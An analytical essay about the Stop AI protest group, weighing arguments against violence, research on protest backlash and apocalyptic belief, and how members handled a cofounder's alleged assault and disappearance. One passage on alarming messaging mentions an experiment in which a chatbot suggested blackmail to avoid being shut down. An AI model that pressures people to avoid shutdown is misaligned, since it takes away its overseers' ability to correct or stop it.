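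Yudkowsky gives several reasons to think violence wouldn't work. An AI company that lost its chief executive would appoint another. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to buy and hire its researchers. A superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other, so only a worldwide ban would work, and that requires governments to agree. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that companies would probably respond to violence by shutting out anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, including the people best able to persuade them, and that opponents could stage an attack and blame it on the movement.

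Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised some fair objections. One thought it exaggerated how pointless local efforts are. Another pointed out that an attacker might hope to frighten other executives or prove how serious the danger is, and might not care that a particular company would survive. Yudkowsky's point about replacement is also an argument against blockading OpenAI's doors, if the aim is to slow AI research directly. A blockade makes more sense as a way to get public attention, but a violent attack would probably attract the wrong kind of attention.

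Anyone who calculates alone whether an attack would help has a further reason to distrust the answer. In a 2016 paper on what they called the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered a group of well-meaning people who can each take some drastic step without the others' consent. Their estimates of its value will differ, partly by mistake, and the person who acts will tend to be the one who overestimated the benefits most. If one person in a thousand decides that an attack would help, the other 999 have probably judged better.

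Many people find this reasoning disturbing because it seems to imply that an attack would be fine if it worked. They think it is wrong to burn down a man's house or kill him, whatever the consequences. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay wanted him to say so more loudly. One of them said that when people on Twitter asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it could stop AI, he denied having said that and linked to an essay on why, for humans, ends don't justify means.

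The moral objection is harder to get around than the calculation because it doesn't depend on an estimate that a person can adjust. Still, some philosophers who believe in strict moral limits allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and extinction is about the clearest such case. Even then, they would require good grounds for believing that the harmful act would prevent the disaster, and there are no such grounds for an attack on one executive or one office.

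Neither reply is much use to someone acting from panic, because both are arguments and work only on a person who is still weighing reasons. Someone in a panic may act because doing nothing has become unbearable, without having decided that the act will help or is right. Time, sleep and the company of people they trust may help them more than a better argument.

Outsiders can't know what state of mind Kirchner was in that November. According to Hall, he had concluded that nonviolence wasn't working. He had reached this strategic judgement in a group whose members regularly cited research in favour of nonviolence. Even if peaceful protest was failing, it wouldn't follow that violence would do any better, but a desperate person can easily miss that.

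### How violence affects a cause

Chenoweth and Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, but their finding has limits here. They classified whole campaigns, so their figures do not show what happens when one person attacks someone in the name of an otherwise peaceful movement. Campaigns may also turn violent because they face a harsher government and were already likely to fail, in which case the violence would explain less of their failure. A movement that wants one new law mainly needs the support of voters and legislators, so studies of public opinion are more relevant.

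In 2021, Orazani and colleagues pooled laboratory experiments on how protest affects public opinion, according to a summary that a reader posted beneath Yudkowsky's essay. Participants read news articles about real or invented protests, some violent and some not, and then said how favourably they viewed the protesters' cause. Nonviolent protest had a small but clear effect, improving their opinion by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). The estimate for violent protest was very slightly negative (d = −0.04), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so the true effect could be a little above or below zero.

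This supports a weaker claim than the one activists usually make. In these experiments, violent protest did not gain the support that peaceful protest would have, but it did not clearly drive people away from the cause. Another reader rightly objected that such experiments miss how a violent group can intimidate people into silence, and that researchers may struggle to publish a finding that violence works. The articles used in the experiments also described protests, and their readers might react quite differently to an attempt to burn someone's home.

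Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found a clearer backlash in six experiments from 2020. Participants supported a movement less when its members used extreme tactics, because they identified with the protesters less. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the underlying cause less. The result is awkward for Stop AI because the extreme tactics included blocking a highway as well as vandalism. Disruption may therefore also cause some of the damage that activists fear from violence.

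Evidence from real elections is rarer. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets regardless of their politics. He concluded that the violence had probably shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%. Riots in dozens of cities are very different from one man with a grievance against an AI company, but the study suggests that the backlash seen in experiments can also affect elections.

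These studies don't settle how a violent act in the name of AI safety would affect the chance of a ban, but together they give no support to the hope that it would help. Someone who proposes to hurt people needs much more than a lack of proof that the violence would backfire.

### Apocalyptic belief and violence

The best recent evidence on apocalyptic belief comes from *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), by the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then surveyed 1,409 American adults. The questionnaire measured how soon people expected the world to end, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much personal control they felt they had, and whether they thought the end would be good or bad. Each participant then read about one kind of global risk, such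 as pandemics, nuclear war or unregulated AI.

Nearly a third of the American sample expected the world to end in their lifetime. People who thought the end was near, and people who thought humans would cause it, saw the risks as more serious. According to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, UBC Psychology's summary of the research Billet did there, people who held both beliefs also supported more extreme action. Stop AI's members hold roughly these beliefs, so the study might seem to confirm Weiss-Blatt's fears.

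The survey doesn't show that apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence. Petrova (2026) explains in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that the researchers' examples of extreme action were devoting a huge part of the national budget to the problem and imposing martial law, both of which are government actions. The study did not measure willingness to hurt anyone, and because it was a survey, it can't show that the beliefs caused the attitudes toward extreme action. Abrams writes that a sense of looming apocalypse can make people more willing to "commit extreme actions", which may be true but goes further than the survey's evidence.

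The survey also shows that the belief would be a poor warning sign of violence. If a third of American adults expect the world to end in their lifetime, that is more than 80 million people, and hardly any of them will ever attack anyone. Billet told DW, the German broadcaster, that there is evidence such beliefs help people cope with an uncertain world. His example was someone who feels they have a part to play and expects a utopia afterwards, whereas Stop AI gave its members a part to play but no promise of utopia if they failed.

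Research on extremism supports the same conclusion. *Vice Explanations for Conspiracism, Fundamentalism, and Extremism*, a philosophical paper, describes the correlation between radical beliefs and radical behaviour as rather low. *The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality*, a paper on people who harass scientists, argues that hostile attitudes alone are unlikely to produce harassment. Some other factor usually has to be present, and a critic won't find it by looking only at what a movement says.

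Commentators often bring up the Zizians, a small cult-like group from the Bay Area's rationalist community. Abrams links the group to six deaths and treats it as an early case of violence inspired by fear of AI. According to City Journal, the killings had no immediate connection with AI activism and seem to have come largely from petty grievances. If City Journal is right, they are weak evidence about whether warnings of extinction lead to attacks on developers.

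Kirchner's case cannot show that the slogans caused anything. Hundreds of people heard them, and only one is accused of abandoning nonviolence. He was also facing a trial and had just fallen out with his colleagues over the wording of a message. Kirchner helped write the group's message, and he may have chosen frightening words because he was already frightened. To test Weiss-Blatt's claim, researchers would have to compare people who heard such warnings with similar people who heard calmer ones, following both groups for years. Serious violence is so rare that even a large study might not detect an effect.

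### Ways of giving the warning

Activists writing banners can't wait for that study, but several changes would do little harm even if Weiss-Blatt turned out to be wrong.

Speakers can state their uncertainty. Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which Stop AI's members often cite, is at most 20%, so he thinks people will probably survive. Anyone who relies on his figure while chanting that AI will kill us all contradicts their own source. "This could kill everyone" is still alarming, but it leaves a frightened listener some reason to keep going.

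They can also avoid fixed dates, since the evidence for these is weaker than the evidence for the danger in general. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A deadline especially harms a peaceful movement because it makes slow methods look useless. Nobody can expect to win over 12 million Americans, persuade Congress and negotiate a treaty in a year or two. Deadlines also expire. When Stop AI announced its October 2024 blockade, it said that some experts thought AGI could arrive that year, and the first year of Kaufmyn's range ended in November 2026.

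Ellen's example shows that a person can warn of extinction without setting a date for it. He puts the long-term chance that AGI would cause extinction far higher than Hinton does, at above 99%. Yet when the October 2024 announcement came out, he publicly disagreed with his colleague about the timing and wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense.

Calling developers murderers is the easiest habit for the movement to drop, because the accusation is inaccurate by the movement's own account of the danger. It is also the accusation most likely to make an attack look like self-defence. PauseAI US, which vets the signs at its protests, says it aims to deliver "a moral message, never a threat". Yudkowsky ends his essay by calling on readers to save everyone, "Sam Altman too", although he expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it.

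Finally, a warning can include something useful to do. No listener can carry out the demand "Close OpenAI", so it leaves a frightened person still afraid and with nothing to do. Attending a hearing or supporting a particular clause in a bill is duller, but an ordinary person can do it and sometimes see a result. Yudkowsky describes telling supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a provision to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules. Despairing activists need to see examples like this, even though he isn't sure that his words made the difference.

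Calmer language does attract less attention. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI. The Inquirer also describes a YouTube video by Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail buried in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. An organiser who has little money and sincerely believes that time is short will often be tempted to use more alarming language.

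Some activists object that it is dishonest to soften a warning they sincerely believe. Yudkowsky argues that one disturbed person's possible reaction shouldn't decide what everyone else may say about a serious danger. He is right that silence would be a bad answer. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it in time to act, and someone who privately expects disaster but talks in public only about job losses is misleading them.

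But most of these changes make the warning more accurate. Speakers who are unsure are being truthful when they say so, and "murderer" isn't a fair description of someone who is taking a reckless gamble. The case is harder for a person who is nearly certain that everyone will die within two years. Like a doctor delivering a terminal diagnosis, they should be truthful when asked, but that doesn't require shouting the news. They can present it as their own estimate, explain what it rests on and admit that well-informed people disagree.

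## Noticing a member in trouble and sharing control of money and leadership

Several of the handful of activists who worked closely with Kirchner say they could see he was under strain, but most said so only after he had disappeared. Because people who know the outcome tend to remember details that fit it, a remark recorded before Sunday 16 November 2025, the day of the quarrel and the alleged assault, is better evidence than a similar one made in December.

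### What people noticed, and when they said so

Hall gave the best early evidence in an October 2025 interview, which KALW, a Bay Area public radio station, broadcast three months later in *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026). He said that members argued and fought because they were under a lot of stress and agreed on little except the need to stop superintelligence. He said the subject could be "very scary and very depressing" for anyone who saw no progress. He knew that others in the group lost hope, which came out as frustration or despair. He did not single out Kirchner.

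Living together added to the pressure on the members. Hall had moved into a house with the three core members in June 2025, and KALW reported that none of them had a day job. Kirchner had earlier delivered food for DoorDash and, according to Techdirt, spent four months in a homeless shelter after moving from Seattle. His housemates, colleagues and co-defendants were largely the same few people, so he couldn't get away from a quarrel at work by going home. He may have been living apart from Hall by November, because Hall later went to his apartment to check on him.

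| What people described | Who described it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, fights and lost hope in the group | Hall | October 2025 |
| AI scientists "putting my family at risk" | Kirchner, in a press interview | Before he disappeared |
| A hot temper, and a fear that AI would kill his sister | Friends and allies | After he disappeared |
| An intensity that led a fellow activist to suggest he take a breath | The activist herself | After he disappeared, about earlier talks |
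| Exasperation with the movement's slow progress | Hall | After he disappeared, about a talk the day after the alleged assault |
| Being "really depressed" but "very guarded" | Kaufmyn | February 2026 |
| Friction with the organisers and their adviser | Ellen | After he disappeared |

Kirchner's fear for his family was public knowledge, but his friends described his more specific fear about his sister only in hindsight. Kaufmyn told Morgan that Kirchner had become increasingly frantic about it and that she had wanted to help. She used "depressed" as an everyday description of a friend, not as a medical diagnosis.

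At least two people noticed something and tried to act on it. The activist who told Kirchner to take a breath had campaigned against nuclear weapons when she was young, and became deeply depressed when people responded with indifference. She understood the strain better than most, but she justified her advice to him partly by what was good for Stop AI, which needed mass support. Someone who already feels responsible for saving humanity may hear that as one more duty.

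Ellen was also speaking in hindsight when he said he felt responsible for not seeing how far Kirchner might go. He had known that he and the organisers were pushing back against Kirchner on some matters, but he had not expected anything like this. His regret, though sincere, doesn't show that he missed a clear signal, because disagreement is normal in a protest group and he had seen plenty of it without violence.

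Weiss-Blatt had warned at the end of 2024 that the stress of expecting an apocalypse "wears down the ability to cope with anything else". Her concern was reasonable, and Hall's interview supports it. But she was writing about a whole movement, and her warning didn't help Stop AI's members tell which of them might be in trouble.

### The election and the quarrel

Stop AI's members elected Hall leader on 28 October, less than five months after he joined. Kirchner, who had moved to another city to start the group, now had a newer member as his leader. If Morgan is right that Reichstadter left in August, Kirchner had also lost his cofounder and closest ally. It is not publicly known whether Kirchner stood for the leadership.

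Hall and some other members disliked the gloomy messaging that Kirchner favoured. Hall thought that very frightened people "just kind of shut down". He later said he thought the disagreement had made Kirchner "feel betrayed and scared", but he was guessing at Kirchner's feelings and had been on the other side of the argument.

From outside, the group seemed to be doing well. Its campaign was "picking up some steam" in early November, according to the SFGATE report excerpted by Briefly, and the subpoena served on Altman had brought it more attention than any blockade. But the trial that excited the group could also put Kirchner in jail. Techdirt gives 20 October as the first day of the jury trial, while KQED reported a December start, so he may have prepared for one date and then had to wait for another.

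The planning meeting took place on 16 November, 19 days after the election and five days before a court hearing. Kaufmyn and Hall told The Atlantic that Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of messaging for an upcoming demonstration. He became so upset that the meeting fell apart, and he left saying he would pursue his idea alone. A summary of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report instead describes a dispute over a banner on the Golden Gate Bridge.

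These accounts are easy to reconcile if the members were arguing about what the banner should say. They are harder to reconcile if the argument was about whether to hang a banner on the bridge at all, since that would have been a dispute about physical danger and arrest. Kaufmyn and Hall's version of what the quarrel was about deserves more weight because both were members of the group and spoke within about two weeks. They may have left out the banner.

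In both versions, Kirchner lost an argument about how the group he had cofounded should warn people. Those who disagreed with him included the group's new leader and a woman who was about to stand trial with Kirchner. A chair from outside the group could have adjourned the discussion and asked someone Kirchner trusted to stay with him that evening. Stop AI had an outside adviser, Ellen, but by his own account he had also been pushing back against Kirchner.

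### Who could release the money

According to Hall, Kirchner came to him later that evening and demanded access to Stop AI's funds. Hall refused because Kirchner's demeanour made him worry about how Kirchner would spend the money, and Kirchner then allegedly hit him. In its statement of 22 November, which Techdirt reproduces, the group said, "We prevented him from accessing the funds."

Kirchner evidently could not reach the money without someone else's help, but the reason is less clear. Stop AI may have required two people to approve any spending, or Hall may just have been the person with the password. The group was a loose set of volunteers, not a formal nonprofit, so it may never have had written financial rules.

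Whatever the arrangement was, it mattered that Kirchner had to ask for the money. If he could have withdrawn it alone, nobody would have had a chance to refuse him or known that he wanted it. Even a small sum can buy a weapon, and this one was probably small, since whoever ran the group's X account once told a critic that the group was poor.

Money can also buy cloth and paint. Kirchner had left the meeting saying he would carry out his idea alone, and he may have wanted the money for that. Nobody has shown what he meant to buy. Refusing was sensible either way, because an upset member who has just walked out of a meeting should not be able to spend the group's money that night. If his request was honest, waiting until the next day would have done little harm.

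The arrangement protected the money better than it protected Hall, who had to refuse in person. If he alone controlled the account, Kirchner had reason to think that pressuring him might work. With a known rule that two people must approve a payment, Hall could have truthfully said that he couldn't release money alone. That might not have prevented the alleged assault, since an angry person doesn't always act for a purpose, but it would have removed one motive for it.

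### How threat assessment works

Threat assessment means judging from a person's behaviour and circumstances whether they are moving towards violence, and intervening early. Much of it comes from the US Secret Service. In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Fein and the Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent Americans since 1949. They found no useful profile of an assassin. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 had sent a direct threat to the target or the police, though many had told or hinted to other people what they had in mind. Many people who make threats also never act on them, so the agency distinguishes between making a threat and posing one.

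In *Making Prevention a Reality*, a 2017 guide, the FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit describes several warning behaviours, which are changes that may show a person's risk is rising:

- Fixation is a growing preoccupation with a person or cause that damages the rest of someone's life.
- Leakage means telling a third party about an intention to do harm.
- Novel aggression is a violent act unlike anything the person has done before.
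- Last-resort behaviour is speech or conduct suggesting that the person sees no alternative left except violence.
- Pathway behaviour means research, planning or preparation for an attack, such as getting a weapon.

Assessors also look at recent losses, such as the loss of a job, a relationship or a position that gave someone standing, because these can remove what kept a person stable. Almost everyone suffers a loss eventually, so it is not by itself a sign of violence.

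Friends and family usually see these changes before any official does. In 2018, FBI researchers reported on 63 people who carried out active shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. On average, the people around each attacker had noticed four or five concerning behaviours, and 56% of the attackers had leaked their intention to someone. In most cases, at least one person who noticed something spoke to the future attacker about it, and in more than half, at least one person did nothing.

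The researchers studied only people who went on to attack, not people who showed the same behaviours and never hurt anyone. A worried friend therefore cannot use their figures to estimate how likely an attack is.

By these standards, Stop AI's members had few warning signs before 16 November. They describe fear, strain and something close to fixation, though fixation is hard to recognise in a group whose members had all rearranged their lives around one danger. Kirchner had also lost standing. But no account of that period describes him threatening or hurting anyone or looking for a weapon. The alleged assault and his reported remark about nonviolence would count as novel aggression and last-resort behaviour, and they came within a day of each other.

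### Why one sign picks out mostly harmless people

A calculation with invented numbers shows why even a good warning sign misleads. Suppose a group has 400 members, about as many as had joined Stop AI's Discord server, and exactly one of them is at risk of becoming violent. Some sign, such as open despair, appears in 90% of people at risk and in only 5% of everyone else. The expected numbers of members who show it are:

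- at risk: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- not at risk: 399 × 0.05 = 19.95, or about 20

The chance that any one of these members is the person at risk is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 19.95) ≈ 0.043, or about 4%.

The sign raises the chance that a member is dangerous from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 23. But organisers who treated everyone showing it as dangerous would be wrong about 20 people, and would still miss the dangerous member one time in ten.

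Real warning signs are often less reliable than this. Despair is common among people who expect to die soon, and if half the harmless members showed it, the organisers would flag about 200 of them. City Journal's warning signs, which include being young, disaffected and sure of one's own righteousness, would fit a large part of many protest movements.

Looking for a second sign helps less than it seems to, because signs such as sleeplessness and despair usually occur together. If the second sign had the same error rates as the first and were unrelated to it, only about one harmless member would show both, and the chance that a flagged member was at risk would rise to 45%. But if half of the 20 harmless members who despaired also slept badly, ten would remain under suspicion, and the chance would be only about 8%.

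A rarer sign is far more useful, even if it misses many people. Suppose that half of those at risk try to get a weapon for an attack, while one in a thousand other members does something that looks the same. The organisers would then expect 0.5 correct alarms and 0.4 false ones, so an alarm would be right more often than wrong. Disclosing a plan to hurt someone is another such sign.

The right response therefore depends on how much harm it does when the alarm is false. A half-hour conversation with each of the 21 or so people who seem desperate would take about ten hours, and most of them would probably welcome it. Expelling them would teach everyone else to hide their despair, and would remove more people than the 19 full-time members and volunteers whom reporters once counted in Stop AI.

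The Secret Service reaches a similar conclusion in its 2018 guide for schools. It recommends a low threshold for stepping in, so that staff can help a distressed student before anything serious happens. It also warns that suspending or expelling a student doesn't remove the danger, and may cut the student off from the adults who could help. A protest group has no teachers or counsellors, but it too loses track of the people it expels.

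A group should therefore respond to distress first with support and conversation, and exclude people only for conduct such as violence or threats. Friends can ask plainly whether someone has thought about harming themselves or anyone else. A 2014 review of research on suicide by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues found no evidence that asking about suicidal thoughts increases them, though many people fear it does. The finding may not apply in the same way to thoughts of violence, but a friend who avoids the subject won't find out what the person is thinking.

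### Practical safeguards

A small group can set up its bank account in an afternoon to require approval from two people. It can tell every member about the rule and keep a small float for printing and bus fares so that ordinary work doesn't stall. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration similarly advises late-night shops to deter robbers by keeping little cash in the till, putting the rest in a drop safe, and posting signs about it. The two-person rule works less well when both approvers live with the person asking for money, or when both find it hard to say no to a founder.

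The case for planned handovers of leadership rests more on reasoning than on evidence. If a group sets the date and length of each term in advance, a founder has time to get used to stepping down and is less likely to take it as a judgment against them. The outgoing leader also needs a real job, agreed before the vote. By April 2026 Stop AI had five co-leaders, according to Goldman. Sharing leadership this way spreads both the power to refuse someone and the burden of doing so. It is slower, though, and might not have reconciled Kirchner to a message he thought too mild.

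The evidence for rest is somewhat better. Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 social justice and human rights activists about burnout for a 2015 paper, and found that a culture of selflessness made it hard for them to look after themselves. The sample is small, and burnout is very different from violence. But the problem is likely to be worse in a group whose members expect extinction within three years, because a week off then looks like a week not spent trying to save everyone's lives. Leaving such people to rest when they feel like it won't work, so organisers can put breaks on a rota, especially after arrests and before court dates, and encourage members to keep a job or a home outside the group.

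Finally, each member needs someone outside the group to talk to. Anyone in Stop AI whom Kirchner might have confided in was likely to be a co-defendant, a past housemate or someone involved in the argument about messaging, which may be one reason Kaufmyn found him guarded. Hall had his Catholic faith and a priest whose advice he had sought before he joined. Other members could turn to a relative, a counsellor or an old friend who has no stake in the group's messaging. Members can name that person when they join, while they are calm, and agree that organisers who become worried about them may call that person.

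## Acting after an assault inside the group

Until the evening of Sunday 16 November 2025, Stop AI's members were dealing with a colleague, Kirchner, who seemed frightened and unhappy. Hall says that by Monday morning Kirchner had hit him and given up on nonviolence. Kirchner stayed in touch until Thursday evening. In those four days, the members had to decide whether to involve the police, whether to let him stay in the group, who should keep talking to him, and whether to warn anyone else.

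### From Sunday to Thursday

The fullest account comes from The Atlantic, whose reporter interviewed Hall and Kaufmyn within about two weeks. Kirchner walked out of the planning meeting and allegedly confronted Hall that evening, demanding access to the group's funds. Hall said that when he refused, Kirchner punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn did not see this, but she went with Hall to the hospital, where both say staff examined him for a concussion. Hall showed the reporter his emergency room discharge form, which is good evidence that he sought treatment but not of who hit him. The reporter could not reach Kirchner.

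Hall said that Kirchner was apologetic on Monday morning but seemed conflicted. As Hall remembered it, Kirchner complained about the movement's slow progress and said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." He could have meant that he now intended to use violence, or that he could no longer call himself nonviolent after allegedly beating a colleague the day before. His reported complaint about slow progress makes the first reading more likely, but even then, the remark doesn't describe a plan to hurt anyone.

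Morgan (2026) puts the remark before the apology. The remark would matter less if Kirchner made it in a rage straight after the blows than if he made it the next day while apologising. The version in The Atlantic is probably more reliable, because the reporter got it directly from Hall soon after the event.

In its statement of 22 November, which Techdirt reprints, Stop AI said that members met Kirchner "later in the day of the assault", and that he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. That timing is hard to reconcile with an assault on Sunday evening, a hospital visit and a talk on Monday morning. There may have been two conversations, or whoever drafted the statement may have mixed up the days. Nobody has reported that the public acknowledgement appeared.

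According to Hall and Kaufmyn, members first called the San Francisco police after the Monday conversation to express concern about what Kirchner might do. The call had no result. No report gives further details of the call, including whether the caller mentioned the alleged assault.

The date of the expulsion is also missing. The Atlantic reports that the group handled the matter privately for a few days and that Kirchner could no longer belong to it. Shortly before 4 a.m. on Friday he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI, so he knew by then. His wording would fit either an expulsion or a resignation, but the group has consistently described an expulsion, most recently in the April 2026 post that Goldman reports. The date matters because an expulsion on Monday would mean that members kept in touch with him for three more days, while one on Thursday would mean that he disappeared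 within hours.

City Journal wrongly attributes to Stop AI the claim that Kirchner wanted the money for a weapon. It also says he disappeared two days after the alleged assault, when it was actually about five. Both errors make the case look more like an attack in progress, and the second leaves out most of the time the group had to act.

Stop AI also said its members did not believe that Kirchner was an immediate threat, had a weapon or had the means to get one. This is consistent with Hall's fear that he might get one, because Hall had just kept him from the money. California also makes gun buyers wait ten days, so someone who went to a licensed dealer on 16 November could not have collected a gun before the 26th. But the members could not rule out a gun he already owned, an illegal purchase or some other weapon.

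### Reporting a crime or handling it privately

Hall had the best claim to make this decision because he was the one allegedly hurt. He had reasons to hold back. Kirchner had apologised and was already facing trial, and an arrest could have led a judge to jail him until then. Some activists distrust the police on principle, and others reasonably worry about sending armed officers to a distressed man's home. Kirchner had also promised to acknowledge publicly what he had done, which offered a form of accountability without a court.

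Besides starting a prosecution, reporting an assault creates a dated record, so an officer who takes a second call on Friday can look up the first incident. Police can also search California's records of gun sales, which Kirchner's friends could not do. A group that keeps an assault private asks the victim to accept the risk of another.

The choice of whether to involve the police may not have been entirely Hall's. California requires hospital staff to report to the police when they treat an injury they know or suspect came from an assault. No account mentions such a report in this case.

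The members told the police they were worried but, as far as anyone has reported, did not press for an arrest. That was sensible on Monday, but they may have called only one of the two police forces that needed to know. San Francisco's police protect OpenAI's offices, while Kirchner lived across the bay in West Oakland, where the Oakland police would normally check on him. No published account mentions a call to the Oakland police that week.

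### What California law allows

Californians can ask the authorities to step in before anyone has been convicted of a crime. The main measures have different tests, and most require a police officer, a clinician or a judge to agree.

| Measure | Who can start it | Test | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | Anyone, usually the victim or a witness | None to make a report; an arrest requires probable cause | No fixed length |
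| Emergency psychiatric hold | Police officers and clinicians whom the county authorises | Probable cause that a mental health disorder makes the person a danger to themselves or others, or gravely disabled | Up to 72 hours |
| Emergency gun violence restraining order | Police only | Immediate and present danger of injury with a gun | 21 days |
| Temporary gun violence restraining order | Police, or a person on a list set by law | Substantial likelihood of significant danger in the near future | Up to 21 days, until a hearing |
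| Gun violence restraining order after a hearing | The same people | Clear and convincing evidence of significant danger | One to five years |
| Civil harassment restraining order | The person harassed | Clear and convincing evidence at the hearing | Up to five years |

Californians often call the psychiatric hold a "5150", after the section of the state's Welfare and Institutions Code that creates it. Staff at a designated facility assess the person and can release them early. Friends cannot order a hold, but they can tell an officer or a mobile crisis team what they have seen. Someone who knowingly gives false information to bring about a hold can be sued. Anger, frightening opinions or a belief that AI will end the world would not justify a hold on their own, because the danger has to result from a mental health disorder.

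A gun violence restraining order bars a person from having or buying guns and ammunition. It doesn't require a diagnosis or a criminal charge, and it can cover someone who doesn't yet own a gun. In 2019, Garen Wintemute and colleagues described 21 California cases in which a judge had issued such an order over a threatened mass shooting, and found that none of the shootings had taken place. This is only weak evidence that the orders prevented shootings, because most threats are never carried out and the study had no comparison group. An order also doesn't cover knives or petrol bombs.

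Volunteering with someone doesn't by itself give a person the right to request one. People who can apply include close relatives, employers and some school staff. A coworker qualifies only after at least a year of substantial and regular contact, and only with the employer's approval, but a loose group of volunteers may have nobody who can give it. People who share a home with the person, or did in the previous six months, can also apply, and these may include fellow activists. Everyone else can tell the police what they know and ask them to apply.

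A more direct option for the victim of an assault is to seek a civil harassment order, which can require the other person to stay away and also bars them from having guns. The public record does not establish that Kirchner met the test for any of these measures.

### Expelling or suspending

Stop AI had promised to condemn violence by its own people. Keeping a founder who had allegedly beaten its leader would have shown volunteers that the rule did not apply to founders, and Hall would have had to plan protests with him. Some outsiders wanted the break to be permanent. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the WIRED report, one reader wrote that Kirchner's time working on AI issues "in any capacity has to be over".

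Expulsion protects the members and upholds the rule, but it also takes away a distressed person's community. Most of the people Kirchner saw regularly belonged to Stop AI, and they were best placed to notice if he got worse. Cutting him off more completely would make the group's meetings safer, but the group would know less about how he was doing.

A suspension immediately gives most of the same protection, because a suspended member can't come to meetings, speak for the group or use its accounts. The member is still waiting for a decision and so has a reason to stay in contact, and the others don't have to make a permanent decision within two days of a hospital visit. But volunteers may think the leaders are protecting a friend, and weeks of uncertainty can be as painful as a clear answer.

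No study has followed activists expelled from a group for violence, so the evidence about what happens next is indirect. In five experiments published in 2001, Jean Twenge and colleagues told some students that the others in their group had rejected them, or that they would probably end up alone in life. These students behaved more aggressively, though not towards someone who had praised them. The aggression included blasting a stranger with louder noise, which is much less serious than an attack.

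In 2018, Clara Pretus and colleagues studied something closer to political violence, with 38 young men of Moroccan origin in Spain. Some of the men played a computer ball game in which the other players stopped throwing to them. Afterwards, these men were more willing to say they would fight and die for values they had not previously held sacred. However, the sample was tiny, and the men only reported what they might do.

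Diogo Britto, Paolo Pinotti and Breno Sampaio studied crime among Brazilian workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, which are rarely the fault of any one worker. The workers' probability of committing a crime rose by about 23%, but unemployment benefits offset the rise for as long as the payments lasted. These workers had lost a wage rather than a cause, and the great majority committed no crime. Still, the finding suggests that what someone has left after a dismissal can affect their behaviour as much as the dismissal itself.

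This evidence fits the US Secret Service's advice to schools that removing a student does not remove the danger. Groups therefore have reason to plan for the weeks after a violent member leaves, though none of this is a reason to keep that member.

On balance, suspending Kirchner immediately and deciding on his membership a week or two later would have been only slightly better than expelling him immediately. He had allegedly assaulted the leader and reportedly renounced the group's central rule, so the group would probably have expelled him anyway, and he might have taken a suspension just as badly.

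### Keeping in touch or cutting ties

The members expelled Kirchner from the group but did not abandon him, which was probably the best thing they did that week. A friend who stays in touch can find out whether someone is eating, sleeping and making plans, and can ask directly about suicide or a weapon. They can also call 988, the national crisis line, which advises people worried about someone else.

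Contact can also put the friend in danger, and the friend may learn something alarming and feel bound to keep it secret. Regular contact can also reassure a group more than it should. Members spoke to Kirchner on Thursday evening and still did not think he was an immediate threat, but he was gone by the next morning. Kaufmyn found him guarded, so he may have told them very little.

The contact should therefore be someone who was not part of the quarrel and who says at the start what they will pass on. Hall cared about Kirchner, but he was a poor choice for the role because Kirchner had allegedly beaten him. After Kirchner disappeared, Hall spent two and a half weeks searching the Bay Area's hills and alleys for him, according to the SFGATE report excerpted by Briefly. Hall feared that Kirchner might turn to violence or come to harm.

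After his expulsion, Kirchner was still a co-defendant of Kaufmyn and Reichstadter, and all three were due to speak at Friday's press conference. Having to appear beside members of the group that had just expelled him, first in front of reporters and then a judge, was an obvious source of strain. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* describes Kaufmyn and Reichstadter speaking at the press conference without him. His defence lawyer could have helped, because the lawyer was outside the quarrel, had a professional duty to him and had a reason to get him to court. It is not known whether anyone asked the lawyer to check on him.

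### Warning possible targets now or later

Stop AI told the police about its fears on Monday but did not contact AI companies until Friday, after Kirchner had vanished. There were good reasons to wait. No member reported hearing him name a victim, a place or a date. Stop AI could not have taken back a warning once a company's security team had his name and photograph, and he had spent a year campaigning against the company most likely to receive it. He might also have stopped speaking to his friends if he learned that they had described him as a possible killer.

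But a warning doesn't have to lead to a lockdown. A security team warned on Monday can quietly tell the front desk whom to look out for. Stop AI had also directed most of its protests at OpenAI, which made the company an easy target to guess. Hall already feared for people who work at AI companies, and they had no say in whether to accept the risk.

California's rule for psychotherapists does not bind volunteers, but it is a useful comparison. Therapists can be liable for failing to protect others when a patient tells them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The remarks that Hall reported on Monday would probably not meet that threshold, so Stop AI was not careless by the state's standard for professionals. However, doing only the legal minimum is not always the best course.

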